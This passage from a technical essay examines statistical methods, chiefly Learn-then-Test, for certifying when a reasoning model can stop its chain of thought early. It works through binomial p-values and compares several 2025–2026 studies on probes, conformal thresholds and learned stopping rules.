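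The economic rule requires an estimate of how much further reasoning would improve a decision, which a model's credence alone doesn't provide. Models also don't seem to adjust their reasoning much to the stakes. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models responded only weakly to point values when they divided a token budget among questions. So when a model stops by itself, we can't assume it stopped because further reasoning wasn't worth the extra computation.

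### Certifying a threshold

A statistical guarantee doesn't require anyone to predict the value of thinking about a particular question. Instead, it uses the rule's errors on past questions to limit its error rate on similar ones. The usual method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, and works with any model. For a rule that stops when some score passes a threshold, it goes as follows:

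1. Define a wrong stop. Choose α, the highest acceptable rate of wrong stops, and δ, the acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that exceeds it.
2. List the thresholds to consider. For each one, assume that its true rate of wrong stops is above α.
3. Run the rule on n calibration questions that nobody used to build it, and count the wrong stops, k. Calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing k or fewer if the true rate were exactly α.
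4. Certify the thresholds whose p-values are small enough to reject the assumption, allowing for the number of thresholds tested.

Suppose that 500 calibration traces contain 12 wrong stops, and the target is at most 5%. If the questions are independent, the number of wrong stops has a binomial distribution, and the p-value is

Pr[Bin(500, 0.05) ≤ 12] = Σ C(500, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(500 − i) ≈ 0.0026

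where the sum runs from i = 0 to 12. If the true rate were 5%, we would see so few wrong stops only about once in 380 attempts, and if it were higher, even less often. With δ at 0.05, the threshold passes easily. It would still pass with 16 wrong stops (p = 0.034), but not with 17 (p = 0.056).

We can then claim that the rule stops wrongly on at most 5% of questions from the same source. The method behind this claim certifies a bad threshold at most 5% of the time. The rule stopped wrongly on 2.4% of the sample, but we can't claim that this is the true rate. We also can't say that the rule has a 99.74% probability of being safe, because that probability would also depend on how likely the rule was to be safe before we tested it.

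In practice people test many thresholds, which gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. These results are invented:

| Threshold | Wrong stops in 500 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 8 | 0.00006 |
| 0.98 | 12 | 0.0026 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 0.034 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.24 |

The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0125, so only the first two pass. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, tests each at the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. It certifies the first three. It needs no further correction, because it can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires fixing the order before looking at the calibration results. The last threshold fails even though its observed rate of 4.2% is below the target,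 because a rule with a true rate of 5% would often have an observed rate that low.

The 5% is a share of all questions, so the error rate among early stops can be much higher. If the rule with 12 wrong stops ended only 100 of the 500 traces early, 12% of its early stops were wrong.

### Applying the method to reasoning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, were early to apply Learn-then-Test to stopping a reasoning trace. They picture a trace as a tree of distinct thoughts, in which each new step either adds a branch or revisits an old one. Reasoning has converged when the tree stops growing. Nobody can observe this tree directly, so they trained activation probes to estimate one of three things:

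- whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now,
- whether its answer now would match its answer at the full budget,
- whether the latest step attempts an answer without adding anything new.

The second probe is the most relevant here because it estimates whether the answer has settled, rather than how confident the model is in it. In one trace, a distilled 70-billion-parameter model had to find the remainder when a term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. The probe gave a 34% chance of a match at step 37 and 72% at step 38, where the model reached the correct answer, 63. The estimate fell to 48% while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 98.5% when the model reached 63 again.

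Wu and colleagues split 1,000 hard math and science questions into 500 for training the probes, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. In three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the stopping rules cut thinking tokens on the test questions by up to 60% with little or no loss of accuracy. With only 50 questions, though, a single answer changes accuracy by two percentage points. The reduction in tokens was at most 20% on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and MATH-500, whose questions differ from those used for calibration.

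The probe for correctness was overconfident in both settings. It had trouble with questions that the model never solves, however long it reasons. The probe for a matching answer avoids this problem and needs no answer key. It generally kept to its target error rate on the new tests.

The guarantee is weaker than it first appears. Wu and colleagues control the probe's average error in either direction, not the share of stops that change the answer. Their formula also uses the same number for the tolerated risk and for the chance of certifying a bad threshold. Their text defines a threshold as valid when the test fails to reject the hypothesis that its risk is too high. This is the reverse of Learn-then-Test, although the steps they list are the right way round.

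A model can also stop because it is not making progress. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two confidence thresholds. The model stops and answers when its confidence rises above the upper threshold, and gives up when its confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the trace grows, so the longer the model reasons, the more confident it must be to continue.

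Each threshold has its own risk. The upper threshold's risk is the share of questions on which the model stops with a wrong answer. The lower threshold's risk depends on what the model would have done had it continued. If the model gives up with ten readings left, counting the present one, and three of them would have been right, the loss is 0.3. The researchers add a safety margin to the observed risk and require the total to stay below the target, instead of using Learn-then-Test. This assumes that the risk changes in only one direction as the threshold moves.

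The experiments tested the method on Qwen3-8B with AIME problems, and each of 40 splits used 50 questions to set the thresholds. The risk on the remaining questions stayed below the target with the safety margin, but exceeded it in many individual splits when the margin was removed. The lower threshold saved little when three quarters of the questions were solvable, but much more when at least half were unsolvable.

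When this rule gives up on a trace, the model's confidence has grown too slowly, but the model hasn't necessarily settled on an answer. If its confidence has levelled off at 0.30, the steady-credence version of the proposal could still attribute a belief to it. But the rule would also give up if confidence were still swinging between 0.10 and 0.50.

### When learned stopping pays

Dong and colleagues asked whether a learned rule saves more than cutting off every trace at the same length. They call a question lost if the model would answer it correctly after full reasoning but answers it wrongly when stopped early. In one trace, Qwen3-32B had to work out someone's age ten years from now, and seven forced answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The correct answer is 109, so the question is lost if the model stops at the third forced answer but not if it stops at the fifth.

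Their learned rule forces answers at up to 14 points and combines eight clues, including the answer's confidence, how long it has lasted, and how often the trace contains words such as "wait". They certified both the learned rule and the fixed limit to lose at most 5% of questions, with δ at 0.05. The table shows the share of tokens saved:

| Model and test | Fixed limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
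| Qwen3-32B, GSM-8K | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% |

With the learned rule, the two Qwen3 models were 2.4 to 2.9 points less accurate on GSM-8K and MATH-500 than with full reasoning. A rule based only on repeated answers and held to the same target saved less than the fixed limit in 14 of the 15 combinations.

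The learned rule does best where answers settle at very different points. On GPQA, a tenth of the Qwen3 models' correct answers settled only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A single token limit for GPQA has to be high enough for these late answers, so it saves few tokens on the others.

The choice of test also affects the savings. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact binomial calculation with a cruder formula, Hoeffding's inequality, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. In the example with 12 wrong stops, that formula raises the p-value from 0.0026 to 0.51, which is too high to certify the rule, even though the rule would be just as safe.

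The guarantee limits how many correct answers are lost by stopping early, not how often the model's conclusion changes. A question can't count as lost if full reasoning ends in a wrong answer, even if stopping early gives a different wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, the models got 18% to 41% of questions wrong after full reasoning, and much of the fixed limit's saving came from cutting these traces short. That does no harm to a service that only needs correct answers, but an honesty test also needs to identify false beliefs, and the method gives no assurance about those.

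The rule's stopping point also varied between runs. When Qwen3-8B wrote new traces for the same questions, the learned rule stopped at the point predicted from the recorded traces in only 53% to 58% of cases, but the overall share of early stops changed by at most five percentage points.

### How far the answer could still move

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, start from a quantity that is closer to the settled point. Let p_t be the list of probabilities that the model would give to the possible answers if it had to reply after step t, and let ℓ be the last step of the trace. The tail variation is the total movement still expected:

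TV_t = E[‖p_(t+1) − p_t‖ + ‖p_(t+2) − p_(t+1)‖ + … + ‖p_ℓ − p_(ℓ−1)‖ | trace up to t]

where ‖ ‖ adds up the sizes of the changes in all the probabilities. Let γ_t be the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. The model may stop when

TV_t ≤ κ × γ_t

for some small constant κ.

The leading answer can change before the end of the trace only if the probabilities move by at least γ_t in total, because another answer has to close the whole margin. TV_t is the average remaining movement, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a limit, and some continuations will move further. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the movement reaches γ_t is at most TV_t / γ_t. When the condition holds, the chance that the answer changes is therefore at most κ. With κ at 0.05, at least 95% of continuations would keep the same answer throughout.

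The condition handles the 391 example correctly. After the model tries 13, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, so the margin is 0.72. In nine continuations out of ten, "prime" falls to 0.01 and "not prime" rises to 0.99, a total movement of 1.70. In the tenth, the model stops after trying 13, so the movement is zero. The tail variation is 0.9 × 1.70, or 1.53, which is more than twice the margin, so the model should continue.

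This calculation depends on knowing what the continuations will do. One could estimate the tail variation by sampling many continuations and forcing answers along each, but that would take far more compute than finishing the trace. Wang and colleagues instead use the recent slope and curvature of the model's confidence. If both are near zero and the confidence changes fairly smoothly, they assume that little movement remains.

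That assumption fails where a stopping rule most depends on it. Over the last three steps of the plateau, the probabilities moved by only 0.06 in total, just before an expected movement of 1.53. Real traces often contain such jumps, as Scalena and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b. A stretch with little movement is some evidence about the rest of a trace, but it doesn't determine the unseen part of the sum.

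The formula that uses slope and curvature also has constants and an error term that nobody knows. Wang and colleagues therefore don't use it to decide when to stop. They train a classifier on slope, curvature, changes of answer and similar clues to predict whether the current forced answer matches the one at the end of the trace. The model stops when the classifier's score reaches 0.9. Results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

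| Test | Accuracy, full → early | Average tokens, full → early |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medical exam questions) | 77.5% → 76.8% | 2,412 → 549 |
| GPQA | 60.1% → 59.5% | 3,882 → 1,695 |
| MATH-500 | 94.0% → 93.2% | 3,951 → 2,019 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% → 66.7% | 6,123 → 3,045 |

The same threshold worked on GPQA, which wasn't used to train the classifier. The savings are good, but they come without a guarantee because the theorem covers the tail variation and not the classifier. Using the classifier's score in Learn-then-Test could add one.

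### Averages and single answers

A certified stopping rule limits the average error over questions like those in the calibration set. Dong and colleagues say that their bound does not apply to individual answers. A test of how often a model lies across 1,000 questions could allow for a 5% rate of wrong stops, but the bound can't show whether the model had settled before it made a particular statement.

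The guarantee can also fail when the questions change. When Dong and colleagues moved certified rules to another test with the same model, the fixed limit and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, a learned rule certified on GSM-8K lost 21.6% of MATH-500 questions, and the largest loss for any learned rule was 45.0%. Most failures occurred when the new test had longer traces, because the rules then stopped too early.

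Recalibrating on the new test brought the average rate of lost questions back below 5% in every case. Recalibrating takes at least 59 questions even if the rule makes no mistakes, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05 and 0.95^58 is just over. To notice that a rule needs recalibrating, an operator has to keep letting the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers, because the model's early answers alone don't show what it would have answered later.

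### Agreement with a trained stop

Agreement with the full trace is a better standard for belief than correctness because it allows for false beliefs, but it has two weaknesses. First, Wu's and Wang's groups compare an early answer only with the last one. A model can reach its final answer, switch to another, and switch back, as Qwen3-4B did in the pie-chart problem. The early answer then passes the test even though the model hadn't settled on it.

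The second weakness is that where the trace ends depends on the model's training or on a token limit. Dong and colleagues compared a distilled R1 model with AdaptThink-7B, a version of it fine-tuned to reason less. On MATH-500, AdaptThink used 56.3% fewer tokens and was right slightly more often (89.9% against 89.0%). But on 3.4% of the questions, the original model was right and AdaptThink was wrong. Each model's full trace would therefore set a different standard for what counts as settled.

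Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that reasoning models have implicit signals about when to stop, but that the usual sampling methods obscure them and can hide a better stopping point. If so, where a model stops on its own doesn't reliably reflect even those signals.

In the runs of the 391 example that end after 13, the forced answer is "prime" throughout, so a perfect detector of agreement would allow stopping before the reasoning began. Dong's standard would allow it too, because the full trace gives a wrong answer and stopping early can't lose a correct one. The tail variation also falls to zero at the natural stop, because the formula counts no movement after it. None of the three would rule out "prime", although trying 17 would show that it is wrong.

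Researchers could fix part of this by extending each calibration trace well past its natural stop, continuing to force answers, and counting a stop as wrong if any later answer differs from the one at the stop. Learn-then-Test would limit how often the rule stops before the answer has settled, at least up to the length of the extended traces. This would require more computation during calibration but not when the rule is used. None of these studies did this. The guarantee would also hold only for the researchers' way of extending the traces, since repeatedly adding "Wait" can lead a model to a different answer than letting it continue naturally.
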